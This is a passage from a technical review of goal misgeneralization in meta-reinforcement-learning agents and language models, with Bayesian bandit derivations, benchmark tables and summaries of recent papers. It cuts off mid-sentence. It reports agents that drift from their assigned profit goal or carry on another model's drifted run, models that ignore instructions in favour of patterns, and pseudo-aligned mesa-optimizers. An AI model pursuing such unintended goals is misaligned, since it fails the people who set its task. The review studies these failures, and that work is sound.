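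MEDAL-ADR could similarly fail to distinguish good bots from bad ones, because its training gave it no reason to represent the difference. If so, a monitor reading its memory could not tell which kind of bot it was following. The agent does receive its penalties as an input, so a monitor could read those directly instead of relying on the agent's features. The agent would also need help from a source other than its partner. In CoinRun, the expert was reliable by design, whereas the sphere-visiting agent already had a partner in view to advise it, and that partner led it astray.

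## Meta-reinforcement learning agents on tasks outside their training range

Unlike MEDAL-ADR, most meta-RL agents have no partner to watch, so their failures don't come from trusting a demonstrator. Some of their tasks are simple enough that researchers can calculate the best possible behaviour and compare a trained agent with it.

### Agreement with the ideal learner inside the training range

Mikulik and colleagues made this comparison on 14 tasks. In ten, a network with an LSTM memory had to predict the next observation, such as a coin toss or a number drawn from a bell curve with an unknown centre. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps, and the training program drew new hidden quantities for each episode, such as a coin's bias or each arm's payout rate. The researchers trained ten networks on each task and compared them with the ideal solution over 500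 episodes.

On the prediction tasks they gave the network and the exact Bayesian solution the same observations, then added up the differences between the two forecasts:

$$d=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{20} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi^{\text{Bayes}}_{t}\,\|\,\pi^{\text{network}}_{t}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the number of episodes, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two forecasts are identical and grows as they differ more. Several strategies can be equally good in a bandit task, so the comparison there used rewards instead. On both measures the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the ideal. Separate training runs differed early on, but all converged on the same behaviour.

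Two systems can behave alike while tracking different information, so Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal states of the network and the Bayesian solution, using the concept of simulation from computer science. For a bandit with win-or-lose arms, the Bayesian solution is a small machine whose state is a count of wins and losses on each arm. This machine simulates the network if every network state translates into a machine state from which the machine produces the same outputs. The researchers compressed the network's memory from 64 numbers for prediction tasks and 512 for bandits to the two to four dimensions that the Bayesian solution needs. They then trained a second network to translate between the original network's states and those of the Bayesian solution.

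Translating from the network to the Bayesian machine worked well on almost every task, but the reverse was less reliable. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network stores more than it needs. For example, the Bayesian machine is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because both contain two heads and one tail. The network may be in a different state after each sequence, in which case the Bayesian machine's state isn't enough to determine the network's.

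The match between outputs is better evidence than the match between states that training produced something like the Bayesian calculation, because the states of untrained networks could often be translated into the Bayesian agent's states about as well. Different input histories probably lead to different internal states in a large random network even before training.

All of these tasks came from the training distribution, except that networks trained on 20 steps could continue to 30. But if a trained agent is close to the ideal learner for its training tasks, we can calculate what that learner would do on other tasks.

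### How a training range becomes an assumption

Take a bandit with arms A and B. In training, one arm pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and either arm may be the good one. A success on A is nine times as likely if A is the good arm as it is if B is, and the same goes for a failure on B. Each of these events multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9, and each opposite event divides them by 9. The whole history reduces to one number:

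$$k=(\text{successes on A}+\text{failures on B})-(\text{failures on A}+\text{successes on B}),\qquad \frac{P(\text{A is good})}{P(\text{B is good})}=9^{k}.$$

Both arms give equally useful information, so the agent gains nothing by trying the less promising one. The ideal agent pulls A when $k$ is positive, B when $k$ is negative, and either one when $k$ is zero.

On the training tasks, this rule always finds the good arm eventually. Suppose the agent succeeds by luck on the bad arm, so that $k=1$. Each further pull of that arm raises $k$ with probability 0.1 and lowers it with probability 0.9, so the agent is soon back at even odds.

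Now change the payouts at test time, so that A pays with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.8. The agent happens to try A first and succeeds. Let $h$ be the probability that $k$ ever gets back from 1 to 0. The next pull takes it straight there with probability 0.4. Otherwise $k$ rises to 2 and has to come down two steps, each with probability $h$:

$$h=0.4+0.6\,h^{2}.$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one applies because $k$ tends to rise. The agent therefore has a one in three chance of never returning to even odds, in which case it never tries the better arm.

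We can extend this to a whole episode of unlimited length. If the agent chooses at random when the odds are even, its next pull takes $k$ to 1 with probability 0.4 and to −1 with probability 0.6. From −1, where it pulls B, the chance of never coming back is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 3/4. The probability that it ends up on the worse arm for good is

$$\frac{0.4\times\frac13}{0.4\times\frac13+0.6\times\frac34}=\frac{8}{35}\approx 0.23.$$

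Its average payout in the long run is about 0.75 per pull. Choosing at random would earn 0.70, and the best arm earns 0.80.

More evidence makes the agent more confident in its mistake. After 60 successes and 40 failures on A, $k$ is 20 and the agent's odds that A is the good arm are about $10^{19}$ to 1. Sixty successes in 100 pulls would be very unlikely for an arm that pays 90% of the time, but far less likely for one that pays 10% of the time. The agent considers only these two possibilities, so it stays with A.

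This is a weak case of goal misgeneralization by the three criteria that Shah and colleagues use to choose examples. The agent does well in training and less well in the test, and it keeps its ability to tally results and commit to an arm. Its behaviour fits the goal "stay with an arm that pays more often than not", which in training led to the same arm as "find the better arm". But either arm satisfies that goal in the test, so the goal is close to trivial. An agent that seeks reward but has a false belief about the range of possible payouts would make the same choices.

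Changing the training might help. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* proposes ways to meta-train agents to act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge, and reports that the resulting agents became sensitive to ambiguity in simple decision experiments. Such an agent might respond to 60 successes in 100 by trying the other arm.

The training range also includes how tasks behave over time. If tasks never change within a training episode, the ideal learner assumes that they never will. Suppose that the agent pulls the good arm 100 times with the original payouts, which brings $k$ to about 80, and then the two arms swap. The old arm now pays 10% of the time, so $k$ falls by about 0.8 per pull, and the agent needs roughly another 100 pulls to get back to even odds. A survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), lists a similar failure as "context inertia":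 a long history outweighs new evidence, so an agent observes new rewards but changes its behaviour late. (MEDAL-ADR did the reverse when it followed its bot onto a new route.)

### What a score on a shifted task can show

These calculations describe an ideal agent, and trained agents may do something else on unfamiliar tasks. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) tested this most directly. A learning method is consistent if, with unlimited data, it finds the best solution to any task. Researchers conventionally count a method as consistent if its inner loop takes gradient steps on the new task's reward, although deep reinforcement learning does not strictly guarantee that it will find the best solution. They do not count RL² as consistent, because its weights stay fixed on a new task and its memory may be unable to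 represent a task unlike those in training.

They compared three algorithms:

- MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017, trains a set of starting weights. It adapts to a new task by changing those weights with policy-gradient steps, which make actions that led to more reward more likely.
- RL² adapts only through its memory.
- VariBAD trains one network to predict the environment from the agent's experience. That network's summary of the task goes to a separate policy, and the weights of both stay fixed at test time.

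They also tested versions of RL² and VariBAD that went on updating all their weights on the test task. To score an agent, they compared it with an untrained network and with a network trained from scratch on the test task for the same number of steps:

$$c=\frac{R_{\text{adapted}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{from scratch}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained from scratch, 0 means it did no better than an untrained network, and a negative score means it did worse.

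In the navigation task, the agent starts at the centre of a circle of radius 1 and has to find a hidden goal on the edge. Its reward at each step is minus its distance from the goal. Xiong and colleagues divided the edge into four quarters, trained on goals in one quarter and tested in the others. In a sparse version, the reward is zero unless the agent is close to the goal. In the remaining tasks the agent controls a simulated animal. A two-legged "cheetah" had to match a target velocity from one range and then from another, or to run as far as possible in a given direction after training on velocities. The hardest shift was between the cheetah and an "ant" with a different body. These are the average scores over all pairs in which the training and test ranges differed:

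| Method | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Cheetah velocity | Velocity to direction | Cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², memory only | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², weights updated | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, memory only | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, weights updated | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

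With fixed weights, neither RL² nor VariBAD scored above 0.27 on any shift. Updating the weights improved every score. MAML adapted well everywhere except in sparse navigation.

The scores of the memory-only agents establish that they did badly, but not what they did. The navigation task is simple enough to show why. An agent that stays at the centre is at distance 1 from every goal. If an untrained network hovers around there, and a fully trained one walks to the goal, an agent that settles at distance $d$ from the goal scores roughly $1-d$. Some idealised agents would then get these results:

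| Where the agent goes | Average distance from the goal | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| To the goal | 0 | 1 |
| Nowhere | 1 | 0 |
| To the point in its training quarter nearest the goal | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| To a random point on the circle | 1.27 | −0.27 |
| To a random point in its training quarter | 1.53 | −0.53 |

RL² scored −0.49, which is close to the last row and is what we would expect from an agent that walks competently to a place where goals used to be. Such an agent would be a candidate for goal misgeneralization. But an agent that drifted off in a random direction and stopped about 1.3 from the centre would also score about −0.49, and its failure would be a breakdown of skill, because it would not be pursuing any goal. We would need a record of the agent's paths to know which one RL² resembled.

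The cheetah results have the same limitation. RL² averaged 0.00 when the target velocities changed, but a cheetah could score poorly on a new target either by running smoothly at a velocity from its training range or by falling over.

### A search confined to where goals used to be

For one failure in these tests, Xiong and colleagues do describe the behaviour. In sparse navigation, MAML explored only a limited area in the direction where goals had been during training. It found no reward there, so it had nothing to learn from. In its simplest form, the policy gradient is

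$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;R\Big],$$

where $R$ is the total reward of a path. If every path earns zero, then $R$ is zero throughout and so is $g$. The weights stay where they are, and the agent searches the same area again.

This behaviour is the best candidate for goal misgeneralization in the tests because it plausibly meets all three of Shah and colleagues' practical criteria: the agent performs badly on the new goals, it still moves with purpose, and it pursues a recognisable target, the region where goals lay in training and where searching made sense then. However, Xiong and colleagues describe the behaviour only briefly and do not measure how thoroughly the agent searched. As with Langosco and colleagues' agents, a false belief about where the goal is could also explain the paths.

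Shah and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that quick tuning would make the agent good at the intended task. Xiong and colleagues measure almost exactly this property with their consistency rate, which is the number of steps a fresh network needs to reach its best performance divided by the number the meta-trained agent needs. A rate above 1 means that tuning was faster than learning from scratch. They warn against reading the rate without the score, because an agent can settle quickly on a poor solution.

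In sparse navigation, MAML scored 0.00 even after extensive tuning, so by this measure it was not capable of the task. But the same algorithm scored 0.80 when it was rewarded at every distance from the goal, and both versions require much the same steering skill. MAML's failure in the sparse version probably fits the formal definition of goal misgeneralization if tuning can include a few rewards for getting closer, but not if the agent has to find the sparse reward by itself.

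### What gradient steps guarantee, and how fast

A policy-gradient inner loop can follow the reward on a task that training never covered, because each gradient step raises the probability of whatever earned more reward. This is an advantage over a memory such as the bandit agent's count $k$, which the agent can only use to weigh the two possibilities from training, however long the episode. The advantage disappears when there is no reward to follow, as in sparse navigation, and it can take many steps to have an effect.

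Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, include a small navigation experiment in which the agent had only a few adaptation steps. It starts at the centre of a square that reaches from −1 to 1 in each direction, and all goals lie on a circle of radius 0.9. The reward is minus the distance to the goal, with a bonus for finishing within 0.1 of it. The test goals could be anywhere on the circle, and the researchers trained agents on three different sets of goals:

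- With training goals spread evenly over the circle, the agent adapted easily to any test goal.
- With goals on only part of the circle, it overfitted to those goals and failed to generalise.
- With goals all round the circle but heavily concentrated in some places, it struggled where training goals had been rare.

Zhang and colleagues used MAML in their meta-RL experiments. Their result for the partial range seems to conflict with MAML's score of 0.80 in Xiong and colleagues' version of the task, but the two studies allowed very different amounts of adaptation. Xiong and colleagues allowed a lot of further training, so training on the new reward could gradually correct a bad starting point. A handful of steps may be enough only when the starting weights already suit the task.

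The partial-range result could be a case of goal misgeneralization, but the evidence does not settle it. The results are training curves and short descriptions, and "overfits" could mean that the agent walked to an old goal or that it moved erratically. Success also requires being within 0.1 of the goal, a region that covers only about 3.5% of the circle, so an agent that stops slightly to one side is counted as a failure, as is one that goes the opposite way.

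The uneven range shows that a task can lie within the training distribution and still suffer. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explained this for goals in mazes, where rare situations contribute little to average reward. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training language models as long-running agents, proves a related result for a bandit with two actions and two contexts. The correct action depends on the context, and the policy's preference for action 1, in log-odds, has two parts:

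$$\log\frac{P(\text{action 1})}{P(\text{action 2})}=(w_1z_1-w_2z_2)+(b_1-b_2).$$

The part with the weights $w$ varies with the context $z$, while the part with the biases $b$ is the same in both contexts. If action 1 is correct in 90% of training episodes, a policy can earn 90% of the available reward by raising the bias for action 1, without using the context. The paper proves that REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, learns to use the context if the two contexts are sufficiently balanced in training. Otherwise, the policy acquires a fixed preference for one action and generalises poorly. We could describe this policy as having the goal of taking action 1, but Shah and colleagues exclude trivial goals of this sort.

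### Inner loops that use gradients but do not follow the reward

An inner loop can perform gradient steps without following the new task's reward. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, describe an agent whose memory is itself a small model, $f_{\mathcal{M}}$, with weights $\mathcal{M}$ that change at every step of an episode. The agent turns each new input into two vectors, $k$ and $v$, and the memory then adjusts its weights so that it can better predict $v$ from $k$:

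$$\mathcal{M}\leftarrow\mathcal{M}-\eta\,\nabla_{\mathcal{M}}\,\tfrac12\lVert f_{\mathcal{M}}(k)-v\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The input includes the last reward, as in RL², but the loss does not measure how much reward the agent earned. The outer loop learned to form $k$ and $v$ on the training tasks, and reducing this loss is not guaranteed to raise the reward on an unfamiliar task. METTA's inner loop therefore lacks the theoretical consistency of MAML's, even though both use gradients.

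The agent still generalised fairly well. Najar and colleagues tested it on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with whole families of tasks held back from training. It succeeded more than half the time on the held-out families of two benchmarks, ML10 and ML45, averaged over five training seeds. The agent was given the goal's coordinates in those tests, so it had to work out how to handle an unfamiliar kind of task, but not where the goal was. Success rates don't show whether a robot arm that failed was carrying out a manoeuvre from a training task or flailing about.

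Language models can also adapt with their weights fixed when the prompt includes a record of earlier attempts and their rewards. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) concludes that these rewards act much like the labels on worked examples. The model benefits mostly from the form and distribution of the attempts, and failed attempts give it only a weak signal about what to avoid. With a policy gradient, by contrast, repeated failure can push the agent to explore elsewhere. The paper also finds that what the model learned in pretraining limits this method, and that rewards in the prompt cannot easily make up for a conflict with that learning.

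### Reading the task from the wrong evidence

Agents can also learn to identify a task from a clue that disappears later. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn from stored recordings instead of acting for themselves during training. For each task, the recordings come from policies that depended on that task. The agent has an encoder that infers the task from a stretch of recorded experience, $X$, and summarises it as $Z$. Writing $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, they split what the summary captures into two parts:

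$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;X_t\mid X_b)+I(Z;X_b).$$

$X_b$ consists of the recorded states and actions, which depend on whoever was acting. $X_t$ consists of the rewards and next states, which depend on the task. An encoder can do well in training by relying on $X_b$. If the recorded robot always walked left in one task and right in another, the encoder can identify the task from the robot's actions without using the reward. At test time, though, the agent has to collect its own experience. If it happens to walk left while exploring, the encoder will identify the task as the first one.

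MEDAL-ADR's training had a similar structure, with the bot's route as the clue. With recorded data, an agent that identified the wrong task and then performed it well would be a good example of goal misgeneralization. Qian and colleagues' method, MetaSTAR, trains the encoder to predict rewards and next states, so that it depends less on who was acting. They report higher returns than earlier methods on out-of-range tasks and on tasks with sparse rewards. We cannot tell from returns alone whether the weaker agents pursued the wrong training task or failed to act competently.

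Memory-based agents sometimes succeed on new kinds of task. Van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers*, trained a recurrent policy to choose which of several standard optimisation algorithms to run on a mathematical problem, and for how long. After training on 100 problems, the policy did better on 100 held-out problems than any single algorithm it could choose, except when it had very little computing time. They report that it also remained robust on families of problems not used in training.

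This may be partly because every action runs an established algorithm that works without any learned policy, so even a poor choice often makes some progress. The policy also receives a description of the problem at the start, including details such as its number of dimensions. An agent that has to produce every movement itself and infer the task from scratch can fail in more ways.

### What the theoretical bounds cover

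Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives limits on how far an agent's performance can drop when the tasks change. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that training used $n$ tasks. Let $J_{\text{train}}$ be the average return on those tasks and $J_{\text{test}}$ the average return on the test distribution. In a slightly rearranged form, the main result for meta-RL is

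$$\mathbb{E}[J_{\text{train}}-J_{\text{test}}]\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{2D}+\sqrt{\frac{2I_\theta}{n}}+\sqrt{2\bar I_\phi}\right).$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and test distributions of tasks. $I_\theta$ is how much information the shared, meta-trained parameters contain about the particular training tasks, and $\bar I_\phi$ is the average amount that each task's adapted policy adds. Collecting more training tasks from the same range can shrink the term containing $n$, but it leaves $D$ unchanged.

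No return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is uninformative once $\sqrt{2D}$ reaches 1, at $D=1/2$. If a share $s$ of the test tasks come from the training distribution and the rest are entirely new, then $D=\ln(1/s)$, and the bound is uninformative when $s$ is below about 61%. The bound is also loose for larger $s$. When $s$ is 90%, the first term alone allows a drop of 46% of the largest possible return, but an agent that does as well as before on the familiar tasks and earns nothing on the rest loses at most 10% of it.

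For the bandit whose payouts changed from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.8, none of the training tasks occur at test time, so $D$ is infinite and the bound places no limit on the loss. This does not mean the failure is large. The ideal agent's long-run payout falls only from 0.9 to about 0.75 per pull.

The result also applies to any rule that turns a task into an adapted policy, so it does not explain why MAML and RL² had such different results in Xiong and colleagues' tests. Because it concerns only returns, it does not distinguish an agent that walks steadily to an old goal from one that stumbles about and earns the same reward. Liu splits $D$ into differences in starting states, in how the environment responds to actions, and in rewards. This could help a designer see which part of a shift contributes most to the bound, but not which goal the agent will pursue after the shift.

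Liu also considers agents that train on a broad range of tasks and then face only a narrow part of that range. This avoids an infinite $D$, but adding training tasks can loosen the bound for this case if few of them resemble the tasks the agent will face. More data on each task tightens the bound.

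## A language model that learned the wrong task from its prompt

A language model can learn a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes this as adaptation without any update to the parameters. In-context learning is an inner loop, like the learning that happens in an RL² agent's memory.

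The outer loop is designed less deliberately than in meta-RL. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, also class in-context learning as meta-learning, but note that it emerges from the pretraining data. During pretraining the model only learns to predict text, and nobody specifies a task distribution, so it is hard to know in advance which task the model will infer from a prompt.

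### Ten dialogues with two unknowns each

In 2022 Shah and colleagues used a prompt to produce goal misgeneralization without any reinforcement learning. They tested Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, on expressions such as x + y − 3. The prompt first described a computer system that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", asking for the value of any unknown and giving the result when it knows them all. Ten example dialogues followed. Each had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for one value, then the other, before answering.

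The researchers then gave Gopher new expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. At each turn, they measured the probability Gopher assigned to asking a question and to giving an answer. Gopher handled one and three unknowns correctly, although no example had shown either. With no unknowns, it asked an unnecessary question. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", then correctly answered 8 after the user typed 6.

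Several rules fit the ten examples, and the tests separate them by the number of questions asked:

| Unknowns in the expression | Ask for each unknown (intended) | Always ask twice | Ask for each unknown, but at least once | Gopher's usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The explanation that Gopher mistook numerals for unknowns fits less well, because the model would then have asked about the 2 as well as the 6.

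The capability requirement is easier to meet here than it was for MEDAL-ADR. Gopher worked out 6 + 2 one turn later, although the user had given it no new information. Its arithmetic errors in other dialogues don't explain why it asked the user a question first. The only harm was one needless question, and the researchers had designed the test to bring out the failure.

### Why more examples of the same kind would not help

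Call the intended rule $A$ and the rule "ask at least once" $B$. Let $D$ stand for the ten dialogues and $I$ for the written description. If the dialogues and the description are independent once the rule is known, a Bayesian reader's odds are

$$\frac{P(A\mid D,I)}{P(B\mid D,I)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(I\mid A)}{P(I\mid B)}.$$

Both rules produce the same dialogues when there are two unknowns, so the middle factor is 1, and adding more such dialogues would not change it. Only the description distinguishes the rules, and it should favour $A$ heavily because it mentions expressions with no unknowns. If Gopher computed something like this, it either started with a strong bias towards $B$ or gave the description little weight.

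The second possibility is plausible because Gopher was pretrained to predict text, and in this text the computer's first reply had been a question all ten times. A predictor using only those counts and the rule for coins with an unknown bias would put the chance of another question at 11/12, or about 92%. So "What's 6?" may have been a sensible prediction of how the document would continue, even though it was a bad reply to the user.

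MEDAL-ADR's misleading regularity, that partners are always right, held throughout the training of its weights, whereas Gopher's existed only in its prompt. One example with no unknowns would have distinguished the two rules without retraining. MEDAL-ADR also had to infer from penalties that its partner was wrong, but Gopher was given a sentence that already separated the two tasks. The user answered the model's needless question without penalizing it, so the experiment doesn't show whether negative feedback would have changed Gopher's behaviour.

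### Newer models and misleading patterns

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Gopher test on a current model. The result is best treated as historical, because it comes from one 2021 model that had not been further trained to follow instructions. Two papers from 2026 test similar conflicts on newer models.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) uses eight simple tasks in which the answers to the examples follow a pattern, such as the same answer every time or 1, 2, 3, but the correct answer to the test question breaks it. As in the Gopher prompt, every example is correct and fits both the real task and a shortcut. OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, tended to continue the pattern, and its accuracy on a letter-counting task stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter version did the real task more often, but it could suddenly lose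 this ability during pretraining.

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested how 13 models respond when a written instruction conflicts with the pattern of earlier replies in the conversation. In one condition, the user asks for the answer "USA" to every question, but the researchers wrote 1 to 50 earlier turns in which the assistant answers "EU". With fixed answers like these, the share of replies that followed the instruction ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. After three contrary turns, only six models still followed it more than half the time. Models followed the instruction more often when they had to write full responses, such as translations or code (43% on average, against 27%).

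Reasoning before answering helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tried it on. With fixed answers, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 17% to 64% and Hermes-4 70B's from 2% to 68%. But Hermes sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the other one.

These conversations are harder to interpret than Gopher's prompt, where the examples all obeyed their description. Here the earlier turns violate the instruction and the user never objects, so a model has some reason to conclude that the instruction no longer applies. The spread from 1% to 99% makes it risky to guess how any particular current model would do on the Gopher test.

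### Rewards in the prompt

Researchers have also put rewards into prompts, which gives a language model the kind of feedback that MEDAL-ADR had. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) found that models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters could learn classification tasks this way, though their reasoning about errors had basic limits.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that models follow the reward. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to make 24 from four numbers using simple arithmetic. A separately prompted copy of the model scored each step of an attempt from 0 to 3, and the next prompt contained all earlier attempts with their scores. The researchers alternated between instructing the model to explore and instructing it to exploit, switching with each attempt. After 50 attempts, the model had solved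 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% for repeated sampling without a memory. Results got worse when the researchers removed the rewards.

Song and colleagues also asked the model to write abstracts of papers that had appeared after its training data ended, and rewarded overlap with the real abstract. Scores kept rising over 200 rounds, while scores from sampling soon levelled off. The model could not have memorized those abstracts, so the rewards probably did guide it. However, the scores measured recall, which can also rise simply because a text gets longer.

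A model that improves when its prompt contains rewarded attempts may be learning only from the attempts, not the rewards. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (also titled *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*) by altering or removing the rewards. They ran Qwen-3.5-9B on two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science. With true rewards, the model did better than when it sampled without a memory of earlier attempts. It improved nearly as much when the rewards were random, missing, or reversed so that the worst attempts had the highest scores.

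They then gave six models the same fixed attempts and varied only the rewards. True rewards led to better results than both random and reversed rewards in only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. This figure probably understates the effect of reward, because it counts ties as cases where true rewards didn't help. A model that solves a problem every time under all three conditions produces a tie, whether or not it used the rewards.

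A more direct measure is how often the model repeats an earlier attempt. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts at a programming problem into the prompt and sampled 500 new programs for each condition:

| Contents of the prompt | Repeats the worst attempt | Repeats the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
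| Same, but with this attempt's reward reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Every change in reward moved the model in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict, so the rewards did affect it. But a low reward didn't undo the effect of showing the model a bad attempt. Measured by the log-probability of repeating an attempt, the largest effect of reward was about 14% of the effect of showing the worst attempt. Reward had the larger effect for the best attempt, where showing it added 0.7 percentage points and true rewards added a further 1.2. These differences are small, and some may be due to chance.

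Marking every attempt as a total failure hardly reduced copying. The model repeated one of the ten attempts in about 27% of its programs, compared with 30.5% under true rewards and 16.3% when it saw only the problem. Telling the model to try something different left the rate at about 30%. This copying resembles MEDAL-ADR's behaviour beside the anti-expert but is much weaker, since about 70% of the programs repeated none of the attempts.

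Song's and Kwon's groups tested different models. Kwon and colleagues used small open models and mid-range commercial ones, and they leave open whether models above 100 billion parameters behave differently. The rewards also differed in detail. A score for each arithmetic step shows where an attempt went wrong, unlike a single score for a whole program. Song and colleagues removed rewards, but reversing them would have been a stricter test of whether GPT-4.1 followed them, and they did not do this.

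### Following the reward too soon

Bandit problems make it easier to tell copying from reward-seeking, because an experimenter can fill the history with choices of a low-reward arm. Schmied and colleagues did this with ten arms, repeating one of them up to 100 times. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model they tested, chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter version did so 14% of the time and mostly preferred the highest-reward arm it had seen.

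The larger model followed the reward but stopped exploring early, trying on average only about 65% of the ten arms over 50 steps. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even when it was correct, they took the greedy action 64% of the time.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports similar persistence in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek, on bandits whose two arms gave rewards equally often. The models almost always began with the first arm, and early wins there led them to stay. At the strictest sampling setting, Gemini chose the first arm 61% of the time on average, with a spread of 0.44 between runs. If that is a standard deviation, it is close to the maximum possible for that average, about 0.49, so most runs must have stuck almost entirely to one arm. People averaged 49% with a spread of 0.18. Sticking to one arm did not lower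 the expected reward in this game, but it would if the other arm gave more reward.

Further training does not reliably fix this. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bandits by reinforcement learning, and the models explored more, though still less than the best strategy requires. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained on bandits earned more overall but became greedier. Within an episode, they chose the best arm either almost always or very rarely. The ideal two-armed bandit agent showed the same split when its payouts changed. In both cases the agent still seeks reward but fails because it settles on an arm too early.

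### Taking over another agent's behaviour

When a language model agent works over many steps, its earlier actions stay in its context and can act as examples. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) finds that agents in a maze imitate these actions regardless of their quality, and that clearing older context helps. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) filled the context of agents in a simulated stock market with meaningless replies. The agents strayed further from their assigned goal as the number of these replies increased, which suggests that copying contributed to the drift, not just distance from the original instruction.

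*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same market for an experiment that comes close to pairing an agent with a bad demonstrator. The system prompt set the goal of maximising profit, while messages during the simulation pressed for lower emissions. Nearly every newer model kept pursuing profit for 30 steps, but the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the stated goal. When the task included a planned change of goal after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

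Some of the other models identified the right goal but only partly carried it out: they invested new money correctly without selling the stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because their prompt explicitly required the agents to use the whole budget, including current holdings. GPT-5-mini did not fully adhere to the profit goal when the prompt was less explicit, but it consistently did with the explicit prompt, so its failure came at least partly from an unclear instruction and not from a different goal.

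## What the cases imply about outer and inner objectives

We can describe the language model that continued another agent's drifted run as having taken over that run's goal, and MEDAL-ADR as having the goal of imitating its partner. Both descriptions summarise behaviour and would hold whatever the networks compute inside. Hubinger and colleagues require more than a summary of behaviour before they credit a network with its own objective.

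### When a trained network is itself an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies using an explicit objective of its own. The definition concerns the algorithm a network runs, so two networks can behave identically even if only one is a mesa-optimizer.

Their example is an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red. It earns reward for reaching a door, which in training is the same as reaching something red. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for the red objects. If it does so by planning routes to red things, it is a pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizer, meaning its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere. A network with a learned reflex to turn towards red could take the same path without having a mesa-objective.

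Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, in which designers set out to produce an optimizer. Lehman (2025) describes an example of meta-optimization, a recent algorithm that creates state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms. A mesa-optimizer, by contrast, arises because searching helps with some other task. Hubinger and colleagues say that work such as RL² seems "the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". They report but do not test the claim that these networks run their own learning procedure.

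They also offer a toy model of why training might produce an optimizer that nobody asked for. It measures optimization power by how many times a search can halve its set of candidates. Training has a total of $P$ to spend on an environment with $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It costs $f(x)$ to build a network that does $x$ of the work itself, on the spot. Whatever remains goes into tuning responses in advance, and training has to divide it among the $N$ situations. Each situation therefore gets

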